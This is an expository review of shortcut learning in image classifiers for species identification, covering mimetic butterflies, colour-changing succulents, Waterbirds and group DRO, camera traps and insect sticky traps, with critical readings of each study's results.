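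A network can also rely heavily on colour and still show a small average loss where a second cue gives the same answer, as with the mixed rule for the red and brown birds. A large loss in greyscale may overstate the network's use of colour, because the network may just handle unfamiliar pictures badly. Training a second network on greyscale photographs from the start can test for this. If it does nearly as well as the colour network, the pictures contained enough other information, which the first network had failed to learn or use.

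A researcher interested in a particular pair of species can report the results for that pair, such as how often the classifier labels a greyscale Indigo Bunting as a Blue Grosbeak and how often as something else. The males of both species are blue, so greyscale may have little effect on this pair, and shuffling tiles might have more because it can cut through the bill. One would expect the opposite for a red species and a brown one of the same build. A table of confusions before and after each change would show this, using predictions the researcher already has and no new photographs.

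## Mimetic butterflies and colour-changing succulents: when the organism's own colour misleads

Some organisms vary in colour between regions or over the year, so ordinary photographs of them can test a classifier's reliance on colour without being converted to greyscale. Because the cue is on the organism itself, a heat map that highlights the organism would look reassuring even if its colour is a poor guide to its species.

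### Two species with the same wings

*Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are toxic butterflies from Central and South America with bright wing patterns that warn predators. Predators learn to avoid a pattern by attacking some of the butterflies that have it. If two toxic species share a pattern, they share those losses, so each gains from looking like the other. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry, after Fritz Müller, who described it mathematically in 1879.

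*H. erato* and *H. melpomene* diverged about 12 million years ago, according to Campolongo, Chou and colleagues (2025) in *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science*. The two species look much alike in any one region, but butterflies of the same species from different regions can look very different. Biologists classify these regional forms as subspecies. For example, *H. erato cyrbia* and *H. melpomene cythera* both have iridescent blue wings with a narrow red band, whereas *H. melpomene vulcanus* is blacker.

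Hoyal Cuthill, Guttenberg and colleagues (2019) measured these similarities in *Deep learning on butterfly phenotypes tests evolution's oldest mathematical model*, using 2,468 photographs of 1,234 specimens from the Natural History Museum in London, one of each butterfly's upper side and one of its underside. The specimens came from 38 subspecies, 21 of *H. erato* and 17 of *H. melpomene*. All the photographs had the same lighting and a plain grey background, so the surroundings could hardly have helped a classifier.

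The team showed a convolutional network the photographs in sets of three, two from one subspecies and one from another. The network turned each photograph into 64 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. If $z_A$ and $z_{A'}$ are the points for the two photographs of the same subspecies, and $z_B$ is the point for the third, training reduced the average value of

$$\lVert z_A - z_{A'} \rVert^2 - \lVert z_A - z_B \rVert^2$$

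This pulled photographs of the same subspecies together and pushed those of different subspecies apart. A small additional network named the subspecies from the 64 numbers, and training also reduced its errors.

After training on 1,500 photographs, the network named the subspecies correctly for 86% of the other 968, compared with 5% expected by chance. The team split the photographs at random, so a butterfly's upper side could be in the training set and its underside in the test set, which may have made the test a little easier.

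They then calculated the average distance between photographs within each subspecies and between every pair of subspecies. Photographs of the same subspecies were closest together. The 19 pairs that biologists had already identified as co-mimics, meaning subspecies that resemble each other where they live together, were next closest, with a mean distance of 1.027, or 0.897 excluding probable hybrids. The remaining 684 pairs were farther apart. The differences between the three groups were statistically significant, but only their order matters because the units have no meaning outside this network.

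In 15 of the 19 co-mimic pairs, one subspecies belonged to *H. erato* and the other to *H. melpomene*. The network placed these pairs closer together than it usually placed different subspecies of a single species, even though training pushed all subspecies apart, including co-mimics.

The family tree the team built from the distances grouped co-mimics together instead of separating the two species. But a few of the 64 coordinates did separate the species, so the network had kept some information about species, although this contributed little to the overall distance.

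### One pattern, three labels

A simplified, invented case shows what this means for a classifier. Suppose both species live in two regions, north and south. All the northern butterflies have orange rays on their wings, and all the southern ones have a red band. Suppose also that the four resulting subspecies are equally common. The table shows how well a classifier could do from the wing pattern alone.

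| Label asked for | Accuracy from the pattern | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 100% | 50% |
| Subspecies | 50% | 25% |
| Species | 50% | 50% |

The pattern identifies the region perfectly and narrows the subspecies down to two, but it doesn't help identify the species. Whether a trait is diagnostic therefore depends on which label is being predicted. The photo's location wouldn't help identify the species either, because it gives the same information as the pattern.

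A badly chosen collection could hide this. If the training photographs included only northern *H. erato* and southern *H. melpomene*, the pattern would separate the two species perfectly. A network could learn to label any rayed butterfly *H. erato*, and it would pass a test on new photographs from the same two populations. But it would misidentify every southern *H. erato* and northern *H. melpomene*.

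Real co-mimics must still differ slightly, because a network that used only their shared patterns could not have named 86% of the photographs correctly. But training does little to make a classifier learn these differences if it can label the training photographs correctly without them.

### Hybrids with new combinations of colours

*H. erato* and *H. melpomene* do not interbreed, but subspecies of the same species do where their ranges meet. Their offspring may look like a mixture of the parents, like something new, or like only one parent. Campolongo explains the last case by dominant genes in *Anomaly Detection*, a set of slides for programmers. For example, red on the hindwing is dominant, so offspring may have it even if only one parent does.

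The programmers were taking part in a competition, which Campolongo and colleagues describe, to detect such hybrids. The training set contained about 2,100 photographs of *H. erato*. Most showed ordinary subspecies, and the rest showed one kind of hybrid, the cross with the most photographs in the collection. The test added other *H. erato* crosses, two subspecies of *H. melpomene* that mimic the parents of the training hybrid, and the cross between those two subspecies.

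Each program had to score every photograph by how likely it was to show a hybrid. The organisers set the threshold so that the program correctly recognised 95% of the ordinary butterflies as non-hybrids, then checked how many hybrids it detected.

*AnomalyHybrid* (Zhao, 2025) reports results separately for the three kinds of hybrid. Zhao fitted simple classifiers to the output of DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on unlabelled pictures. The ranges in the table come from two classifiers and a combination of them. The last column shows the results when the training set also included artificial hybrids, which a program made by giving the outlines of one butterfly the colours of another.

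| Hybrids in the test | Caught after ordinary training | Caught after adding artificial hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| The *H. erato* cross seen in training | 85–92% | 81–86% |
| Other *H. erato* crosses | 4–14% | 32–43% |
| The *H. melpomene* cross that mimics the first | 61–62% | 48–52% |

The threshold let the program wrongly flag 5% of ordinary butterflies, so scoring photographs at random would also catch about 5% of hybrids. With ordinary training, the classifiers did little better than this on new *H. erato* crosses. They did much better on a cross from another species, because it resembled the hybrid they were trained on. They seem to have learned what that hybrid looks like rather than what hybrids have in common.

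The figures for the new crosses are rough because this group probably had only 28 photographs (all the figures are multiples of 1/28), compared with 365 and 248 in the other two groups. Of the 28, 17 came from a single cross. The best result was 4 out of 28 after ordinary training and 12 out of 28 with artificial hybrids.

In another competition entry, *Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering*, Ruan, Fang and colleagues (2025) started from BioCLIP, an image encoder trained with each organism's taxonomic names. They labelled each hybrid as half one parent subspecies and half the other, and flagged a photograph as suspicious if no single subspecies received a probability above 75%. Randomly altering the colours of the training photographs raised their overall score from 0.27 to 0.44, perhaps because the earlier version had depended too much on exact shades.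 Some labels in their results table don't match the numbers, so it is hard to tell which kind of hybrid benefited.

### Succulents that turn red

The butterflies' colours vary by region, but many individual succulents change colour. *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (2023) presents CDLT, a dataset designed to include such changes. Its photographs were taken in 38 Chinese cities over 47 consecutive months, at different seasons and times of day. Four experts or experienced growers checked the images in each category. In machine learning, "concept drift" means a change over time in the relation between the input and the label.

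In *Coping with Change*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2023) used 5,091 of the photographs for training and 4,458 for testing. These covered 258 categories, some of which are cultivated varieties. They also made a seasonal split, taking 75% of each category's training photographs from winter and spring and 25% from summer and autumn, which should have left more summer and autumn photographs for the test.

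A vision transformer's test accuracy fell 7.6 percentage points, from 76.0% on the original split to 68.4% on the seasonal one. Methods based on ResNet-50, the convolutional network from the texture experiments, lost 1.8 to 5.3 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that transformers lose more accuracy from such a change, but their results for flowers don't support this as a general rule. When they split the Oxford flower collection unevenly by colour or stage of growth, the ResNet-50 methods lost about 10 to 14 points and the transformers at most about one.

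When a plant changes colour with the season, its leaf shape, lighting and surroundings may change too. Ye and colleagues made Grad-CAM heat maps for a ResNet-50 to see what went wrong in individual cases. Most of the training photographs of one sedum, Redberry, showed plants with green tops. The network classified green test plants correctly, and the heat map highlighted the part that identifies the variety. It misclassified the test plants that had turned red, for which the map highlighted mainly the background and some irrelevant green leaves.

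The second category was an echeveria that was green or pale yellow in the training photographs. In test photographs where the plant had similar colours, the map covered all of it. When the plant had changed colour, the map covered only the areas that still had a colour from the training photographs.

Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relied heavily on colour. The shift towards the remaining green areas fits this explanation well but doesn't prove it, because heat maps don't separate colour from texture and shape, and these are a few selected examples. The maps could look the same if the network had relied on a leaf shape that differed in the red plants. Changing only the colour of a red plant in the photograph would test the explanation more directly.

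According to Ye and colleagues, experienced growers avoid this mistake because they know the colours change. Experts tell one pair of similar succulents apart by their leaf tips and stems, because leaf colour is unreliable.

### Training for cues that stay the same

Ye and colleagues propose a method called IMS, for "invariant and minimum sufficient" representations. It adds two penalties to ordinary training. The first requires the training photographs to be in groups, ideally taken under different conditions. Let $R^e$ be the average classification error in group $e$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that the network extracts from photograph $x$. Training then minimises

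$$\sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \eta \left\lVert \nabla_{g|g=1} R^e(g \circ \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right) + \beta H(\Phi(x))$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. The number $g$ multiplies the network's output and stays at 1, but the gradient measures how quickly a group's error would change if $g$ moved slightly. Suppose green is strong evidence for a variety in spring and weak evidence in autumn. A network that relies on green would then do better with a larger multiplier in spring and a smaller one in autumn. No single value suits both seasons, so the penalty is high. A leaf tip that is equally informative in both seasons does not create this conflict.

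The last term, $H$, is the entropy of the features, which measures how much information they contain. Penalising it encourages the network to discard details that aren't needed to predict the label.

| Network | Succulents, original split | Succulents, seasonal split | Flowers, original split | Flowers, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTS-Net, a method based on ResNet-50 | 74.3% | 69.0% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
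| ResNet-50 with IMS | 72.7% | 69.6% | 96.2% | 86.1% |
| Vision transformer | 76.0% | 68.4% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Vision transformer with IMS | 77.9% | 70.8% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

IMS raised the vision transformer's accuracy by 2.4 points on the seasonal split and 1.9 points on the original split, so the gap between them shrank only from 7.6 points to 7.1. Most of the gain therefore seems to be a general improvement, and the network remained nearly as sensitive to the season as before.

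The way IMS forms its groups may explain this. The succulent photographs came with their season recorded, but Ye and colleagues used a clustering program to group the photographs in each training set by similar features, so that the method would also work on datasets without such records. These groups need not correspond to seasons. On CUB, the first penalty alone raised accuracy from 90.41% to 91.13% with five such groups, and to 90.88% with five random groups. Random groups differ in their mixture of conditions only by chance, so they shouldn't reveal which cues are stable. They still produced more than half of the gain, which suggests that the penalty helps mostly in some other way.

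With IMS, the heat maps often highlighted a smaller part of the bird or plant. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had found the essential features. But a small patch of belly can be just as unreliable as the whole belly if the belly's colour changes with the season.

### Birds that change with season, sex and age

The Indigo Bunting presents the same problem. All birds labelled "breeding male Indigo Bunting" are blue, but the label "Indigo Bunting" also covers the brown females, which a classifier can't identify by blue.

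The visual categories in NABirds, which separate birds of one species by sex, age or plumage, deal with this. With these finer labels, a classifier can treat a blue male and a brown female as two separate things to recognise. To get a probability for the species, one adds up those for its categories. If there were one category for blue buntings and one for brown ones, then for a photograph $x$

$$P(\text{bunting} \mid x) = P(\text{blue bunting} \mid x) + P(\text{brown bunting} \mid x)$$

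The finer labels also make failures easier to find, because a researcher can calculate accuracy for brown birds alone. But they don't remove the cause, because errors on rare brown birds still add little to the average error.

Experts also have to anticipate a difference before they can make a category for it. Ye and colleagues give the example of the pied and green kingfishers in CUB. Wing colour and pattern usually separate the two easily, but one photograph shows a pied kingfisher whose wings look more like a green kingfisher's. Ye and colleagues recommend the area around the eye as a more reliable cue. A separate category for each sex or season would not help if the difference came from the light or from an unusual individual.

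In four datasets, Ye and colleagues also tested whether the training and test photographs of each category had the same distribution of features from a pretrained network. Significant differences were especially common in NABirds and CDLT. The test doesn't identify what differed, so plumage is only one possible reason for the result in NABirds.

### Missing photographs or a shortcut?

One could object that these failures have little to do with shortcuts and that the researchers just needed more photographs. Nobody can expect a network to recognise a red plant if all the plants of that variety in its training set were green.

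The objection is partly right, but a failure can involve both missing data and a shortcut. A cue often looks reliable in training because the photographs that would contradict it are missing. The important question is whether the available photographs could have supported a better rule. If the leaf tips separate two varieties when both are green, a network could have learned to use them, and it would then have recognised the red plants too. If colour was the only visible difference, no method of training on those photographs would have been enough.

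The butterfly results give some evidence that much of the failure came from how the classifiers had used the data. Zhao's program made its artificial hybrids by recombining photographs, so they added no new observations of real hybrids, but with them the classifiers detected up to three times as many of the new crosses. Zhao did add the assumption that a hybrid combines the appearance of two butterflies. The artificial hybrids also made the classifiers worse on the other two kinds.

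The succulent case is less clear. In the seasonal split, a quarter of the training photographs came from summer and autumn, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many of those showed plants that had changed colour. IMS got better results from the same photographs, which shows that ordinary training had not made full use of them. Since IMS helped almost as much on the original split, the improvement is weak evidence about the red plants in particular.

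Training a second network on greyscale images would again help, if the researcher compared the two networks on the red plants alone. If the greyscale network recognised more of them, the objection would fail. If both did badly, missing data would be the more likely explanation, although the plants' shape might also have changed.

Adding photographs of red plants to the training set would be a weaker test, because accuracy would probably rise under either explanation. The new photographs would fill a gap in the data and also make green a less reliable sign of the variety.

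## Waterbirds, camera traps and insect traps: when the background gives the answer

The museum photographs of butterflies had a plain grey background, so a classifier had to identify the species from the insect itself. Most photographs of wild animals also show the animal's surroundings, which are often related to its species. Ducks tend to appear on lakes and woodpeckers on tree trunks, so a network can classify many ducks correctly by recognising the lake. An out-of-distribution test can expose this shortcut by including ducks in other places. The best-known test of this kind uses composite pictures for which researchers chose the backgrounds. Photographs from camera traps and of beetles on coloured sticky traps provide less artificial cases.

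### Birds pasted onto land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from the CUB photographs. They relabelled the 200 species as either "waterbirds" (seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins, grebes and mallards) or "landbirds" (everything else). They then used CUB's outline of each bird to cut it out and paste it onto a new scene. The water scenes showed an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes showed a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

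In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were placed on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the other background. This gives four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show waterbirds on land. These figures are enough to estimate the sizes of the other groups and the score of a rule that uses only the background.

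| Group | Training pictures | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,490 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |

A rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the training pictures. In the test set, half of the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so the same rule would be right for 50%.

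Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If $A_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the pictures, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g w_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g$$

Sagawa and colleagues weighted their average by the groups' shares of the training set, so it estimates how well the model would do if birds kept to their usual backgrounds. A pretrained ResNet-50, trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training pictures, so getting 40% of them wrong would lower the average by less than half a point.

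A worst-group accuracy of 60% is also far above the 0% that a rule using only the background would score. The network must have learned a lot about the birds themselves, and the background seems to have swayed its answer in the harder cases.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training reduces the average error over all pictures. Sagawa and colleagues instead tried to reduce the error of whichever group had the highest:

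$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $n_g$ is the number of pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the error on picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$. They call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It works as follows:

1. Give each group a weight, starting with equal weights.
2. Take a picture from one of the groups and calculate the network's error on it.
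3. Raise that group's weight by an amount that grows with the error, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the picture, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high.
5. Repeat with another picture.

A group that the network keeps misclassifying gains weight, which gives it more influence on the parameters. The method needs a group label for every training picture, so someone has to know in advance which background might cause errors. It doesn't need group labels after training.

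A large network can memorise the training set. The ordinary ResNet-50 already classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. When even the worst group has almost no error, the method has little left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training pictures perfectly, either by using a penalty on large parameters 10,000 times stronger than usual or by ending training after one pass through the training set instead of 300.

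| Setting | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The paper's claim that group DRO brings no improvement under the usual settings holds for its face dataset but not for Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose by 17 points.

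The ordinary network that stopped after one pass scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to the 95% and 0% that the background rule would score. It may have learned the background first and the birds later, much as the networks trained on coloured figures settled on colour, but two accuracies are not enough to establish this.

Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's error, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the landbirds on land, so training gives those waterbirds more weight. With the strong penalty, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

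A simpler method did almost as well as group DRO. In a further comparison, with a wider search for good settings, the researchers drew pictures from the four groups equally often and otherwise trained in the ordinary way. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. So on Waterbirds, most of the benefit came from giving the rare groups more weight. Group DRO had a larger advantage over equal sampling on a language task, where equal sampling didn't help at all.

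### Retraining only the last layer

If an ordinary network has learned the birds as well as the backgrounds, it may be enough to change how it combines them. Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced a few years after Waterbirds, does this in three steps:

1. Train a network on the skewed data in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a smaller set of pictures in which all groups are equally large, preferably ones that the network has not seen.
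3. Keep all the earlier layers fixed and retrain the last layer on the balanced set.

The last layer is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. In the skewed data, a feature that responds to water helps predict the label, so training gives it a high weight. In the balanced set that feature is useless, so training lowers its weight and raises the weights of features that respond to the bird. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that the original experiments used a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training set and got results similar to those of group DRO. This fits the finding of Hermann and colleagues that a network's internal activations can contain much more information about shape than one would infer from its answers.

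The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If there are only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, the set can't have more than 224.

### Do the repairs work with very little data?

Clever Hans, named in Delzer and Bender's title, was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals. Researchers use the name for models that take shortcuts. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting such a model, all starting from the same flawed network: group DRO, last-layer retraining, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both look for a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the unwanted cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to it. CFKD retrains the network on counterfactual edits of its training images.

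None of their pictures showed birds. They used four collections in which they controlled the unwanted cue, and one in which it occurred naturally:

- Squares: the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the unwanted cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: the label is whether a person is smiling, and the unwanted cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- Blond: the label is whether a person has blond hair, and the unwanted cue is gender.
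- Camelyon17: the label is whether tissue contains cancer, and the unwanted cue is a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
- Follicles: the label is the stage of an ovarian follicle, which depends on its layers of cells, and the unwanted cue is its size.

They deliberately made the task hard. Except for Follicles, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. In the "symmetric" version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the "asymmetric" version, the cue was skewed in only one class. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images, rounded to the nearest per cent. For these results, the methods that need group labels were given the correct ones.

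| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 2% | 5% | 50% | 37% | 54% | 88% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12% | 50% | 59% | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7% | 34% | 5% | 28% | 33% | 51% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1% | 2% | 43% | 14% | 65% | 84% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38% | 36% | 39% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 41% | 42% | 43% | 56% | 66% | 68% |
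| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9% | 23% | 54% | 63% | 69% | 46% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42% | 61% | 76% | 65% | 55% | 36% |
| Follicles | 48% | 71% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Most of the corrections helped, but few of the corrected networks performed well. No method was best in every case, and only three of the 45 corrected results are above 80%: CFKD on symmetric Squares and asymmetric Smiling, and RR-ClArC on asymmetric Squares.

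CFKD did best overall, with the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups on six of the nine datasets. Delzer and Bender used this average to compare methods. But CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17, where group DRO did best.

Several features of the comparison favour CFKD. The method needs a teacher to label the edited images, and the comparison used a second network, trained on data without the unwanted cue, instead of a human expert. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent replication would be useful. Last-layer retraining had to use images that the network had already learned, usually only 32 of them. The network nearly always classified these with perfect accuracy, which left little error to correct. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made retraining less effective. It did well on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group, but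 the worst-group figures for Follicles are rough because the smallest group has only about a dozen test images.

Choosing between versions of a corrected network was also unreliable. If a rare group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a poor network can classify both images correctly by luck.

In practice, nobody may know which images belong to which group. Delzer and Bender tried to identify the groups with SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into clusters in the hope that each cluster corresponds to a different way of reaching an answer. It gave usable labels for five of the nine datasets and worked consistently only on Squares. On Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar, and on Blond it tended to sort faces by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts, but they weren't the ones under study.

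### Is Waterbirds too artificial?

The Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto separate backgrounds, which produces odd images such as an albatross in a bamboo forest. The light on the bird may not match the light in the scene, and the bird may be standing on nothing. These flaws occur in all four combinations of bird type and background, so they don't favour one label, but they may make the images harder or easier to classify than real photos.

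The two labels, waterbird and landbird, are a bigger problem for identifying similar species. A gull and a sparrow differ in shape, size and colour, so a network that ignores the background can still use those differences. Indigo Buntings and Blue Grosbeaks are both labelled as landbirds, so the network doesn't have to tell them apart. A method that does well on Waterbirds may do much less for a pair that differs only in the bill, because the network may never have learned to detect differences in the bill.

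The shortcut is also easier to fix in this dataset than it usually would be. The researchers knew which cue was spurious and had a group label for every picture. Their validation set was balanced like the test set, which helped them choose settings that work for rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a typical validation set would be as skewed as the training data. Delzer and Bender object to balanced validation sets like this one, arguing that they make methods look more robust than they would be in practice.

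Still, the artificial construction helps isolate the effect of the background. The researchers chose the background for each bird, so waterbirds on land should not differ systematically from waterbirds on water in any other way. If a network does worse on waterbirds on land in the test, the background is almost certainly the reason. In natural photographs, a duck on land may also be in a different posture, with its legs visible, and closer to the camera, and any of these differences could contribute to the errors.

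### Camera traps that stay in one place

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when an animal passes. Its background is nearly the same in thousands of frames, so if badgers visit one camera and foxes another, a network can tell them apart by the trees. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) drew attention to the difficulty of recognising animals in new places. The iWildCam competitions later tested classifiers on images from cameras absent from the training data.

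Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition Over Time* that ecologists often have a different problem. They leave a camera in one place for months or years and want the classifier to keep working there as plants grow, snow falls and animals migrate.

The team collected pictures from 546 camera traps, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, let a network learn from all the periods up to a given date, and tested it on the next one. They cropped each picture around the animal but enlarged the crop by half to keep some of the background. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each species.

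They started with BioCLIP 2, a successor to the encoder used in the butterfly competition, which can match pictures to the names of more than 800,000 species. Given a list of the species to expect at each camera, but no training on that camera's pictures, it scored above 90% on 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% on 162 others.

Ordinary retraining on a camera's own pictures made the results worse on all 20 cameras the team tested, which were chosen to cover a wide range of initial accuracies. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%.

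The network may have learned last month's background, but changes over time can't be the whole explanation. The team also trained networks on pictures from all periods at once, including the periods of the test pictures, and these still did worse than the original BioCLIP 2 on 214 of the 546 cameras. The other main cause the team identifies is that the two most common species account for an average of about 71% of a camera's pictures, leaving very few examples of the rest to train on.

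Suppose a camera records five species, and a network always identifies the two most common ones correctly but never predicts the other three. If those two species make up 71% of the images, the network's ordinary accuracy is 71%, but its balanced accuracy is only 40%. In this example, the network misidentifies every image of the other three species without using the background.

Jeon and colleagues got better results by combining two changes. The first, called LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so the network loses less of what it already knew. The second changes the error measure to

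$$\ell = -\log \frac{n_y e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c e^{s_c}}$$

where $s_c$ is the network's score for species $c$, $n_c$ is the number of training pictures of that species, and $y$ is the correct species. The counts already account for how common each species is, so the scores don't have to. When the network classifies new pictures, the counts are left out, and it no longer favours the common species as much.

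In tests on pictures from all periods, either change alone improved accuracy by less than one point, but the two together improved it a great deal. In the month-by-month test on the 20 cameras, they raised average accuracy to 82.2%. The paper describes the improvement over the original BioCLIP 2 as consistent, but accuracy was lower than the original's on five of the 20 cameras. A network trained with the same two changes on all periods at once reached 90.4%, which gives an idea of how much differences between periods still lower accuracy.

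The team also measured how much the mix of species changed from one period to the next. If $p_j^c$ is the share of pictures in period $j$ that show species $c$, the change between two periods is

$$\sum_c \left| p_j^c - p_{j+1}^c \right|$$

For example, if a camera records 80% deer and 20% foxes one month and equal numbers the next, the change is 0.6. The study doesn't measure changes in vegetation, light or snow this way, so it shows that backgrounds change but not how much of the lost accuracy this explains. Jeon and colleagues describe uneven numbers of species and changes over time as entangled.

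### Beetles on coloured sticky traps

Farmers and warehouse managers monitor insect pests with sticky traps, which come in different colours because different colours attract different insects. In *Trap colour strongly affects the ability of deep learning models to recognize insect species*, Ong and Høye (2024) tested whether a classifier trained on images from traps of one colour works on images from traps of another.

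The researchers bred two common pests of stored food, the red flour beetle and the rice weevil, and placed dead specimens on blue, yellow, white and transparent traps. They photographed about 300 of each species with each of three devices (a digital SLR camera, a webcam and a phone), always in a box with white light. This gave 1,800 images. They made five datasets for each device, one per trap colour and one that mixed all four, for a total of 15. They then trained four convolutional architectures on each dataset, producing 60 networks.

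The highest accuracy within one trap colour was 95%, which the MobileNetV2 architecture reached on transparent traps; guessing would give 50%. When MobileNetV2 learned from transparent traps and then classified beetles on the other colours, its F1 score was at least 0.85. F1 combines the share of beetles given a species' name that belong to that species with the share of the species' members that get that name, and a perfect score is 1. Networks trained on yellow or blue traps did significantly worse on other colours.

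Networks trained on SLR pictures also did poorly on those from the webcam and the phone, although all the pictures were reduced to the same size. The device nevertheless came behind trap colour and architecture in a statistical ranking. That ranking used results from networks tested on the same device they were trained on, so it is weak evidence about what happens when someone changes the camera. The accompanying regression is also hard to interpret because it has a single coefficient for trap colour. This suggests that Ong and Høye coded the five kinds of trap as points on one numerical scale, though colours have no natural order.

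In this experiment, unlike in Waterbirds, the background colour gave no clue to the species, because both species appeared on every colour of trap. A network trained only on blue traps could not have used blue as a shortcut. Its failure on yellow traps would have to come from something else, such as beetle features that look different against yellow.

There may have been another shortcut, however. Each trap held 15 beetles of a single species, so any scratches, dust or smears of glue on a particular trap appeared with only one label. The paper doesn't mention keeping all the pictures from one trap together in either the training or the test data. If they were in both, a network could have gained some accuracy by recognising the trap.

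The experiment also doesn't separate colour from contrast. Changing a trap from yellow to blue changes both the hue behind a brown beetle and how strongly the beetle stands out. In Ong and Høye's Grad-CAM heat maps, beetle and background were more clearly separated on transparent traps than on blue or yellow ones, which they suggest may explain the better results on transparent traps. Yet they also say that phones and webcams have trouble focusing on transparent traps because the contrast is too low. Both may be true, since a camera's autofocus and a network depend on different kinds of contrast, but the role of contrast remains unclear.

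All three devices also set their white balance automatically. This adjusts the colours of a picture to compensate for the lighting, and a large blue surface can make the adjustment inaccurate. The trap may therefore have changed the insect's colour in the picture as well as its background, so that the same beetle appeared a different shade of brown on each trap.

Converting the existing pictures to greyscale and repeating the tests across trap colours could settle part of this. If networks then performed well on a new trap colour, hue was probably the problem. If they still failed, contrast or surface texture would be the more likely cause. It would also help to photograph the beetles on traps of different hues but equal brightness, with the white balance fixed.

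### What a fall in accuracy leaves open

A drop in accuracy on an out-of-distribution test shows that something the model needed has changed, but not what. When accuracy falls at a camera trap in winter, the network may have relied on green leaves, but the animals may also have grown thicker coats, the nights may be longer, or a rare species may have become common. The beetle example shows that accuracy can fall on a new background even if the old one carried no information about the label.

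Waterbirds can show that a network relies on the background, but not which feature of the background it uses. The network may have responded to the colour blue, the texture of waves or the absence of tree trunks. Each would call for a different remedy, and a network that relied on blue might misclassify a landbird against a clear sky.

Steady accuracy on new cameras can also mislead. If they all stand in the same kind of woodland as the old ones, a network that relies on the background will still score well.

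Camera traps often take pictures when no animal is present, which allows another simple check. A researcher could give these empty frames to the classifier and see whether its guesses match the species usually seen at that camera. If they do, the background carries information that the network can use. To find out whether the background affects the answer when an animal is in view, the researcher would have to keep the animal and change the background.

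### When habitat is good evidence

The background can also be useful evidence. Birdwatchers use habitat all the time to identify species, and they would question a report of a puffin in a forest. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* reports that adding habitat information to bird classifiers raised accuracy on NABirds by up to 0.83 percentage points. The gain is small, perhaps because ordinary photographs already show much of the habitat.

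The average accuracies on Waterbirds also support the birdwatchers. In the comparison that searched more settings, ordinary training averaged 97.0% and group DRO 93.5%. If birds kept to the backgrounds of the training set, the ordinarily trained network, which used the background, would make less than half as many mistakes as the group DRO network.

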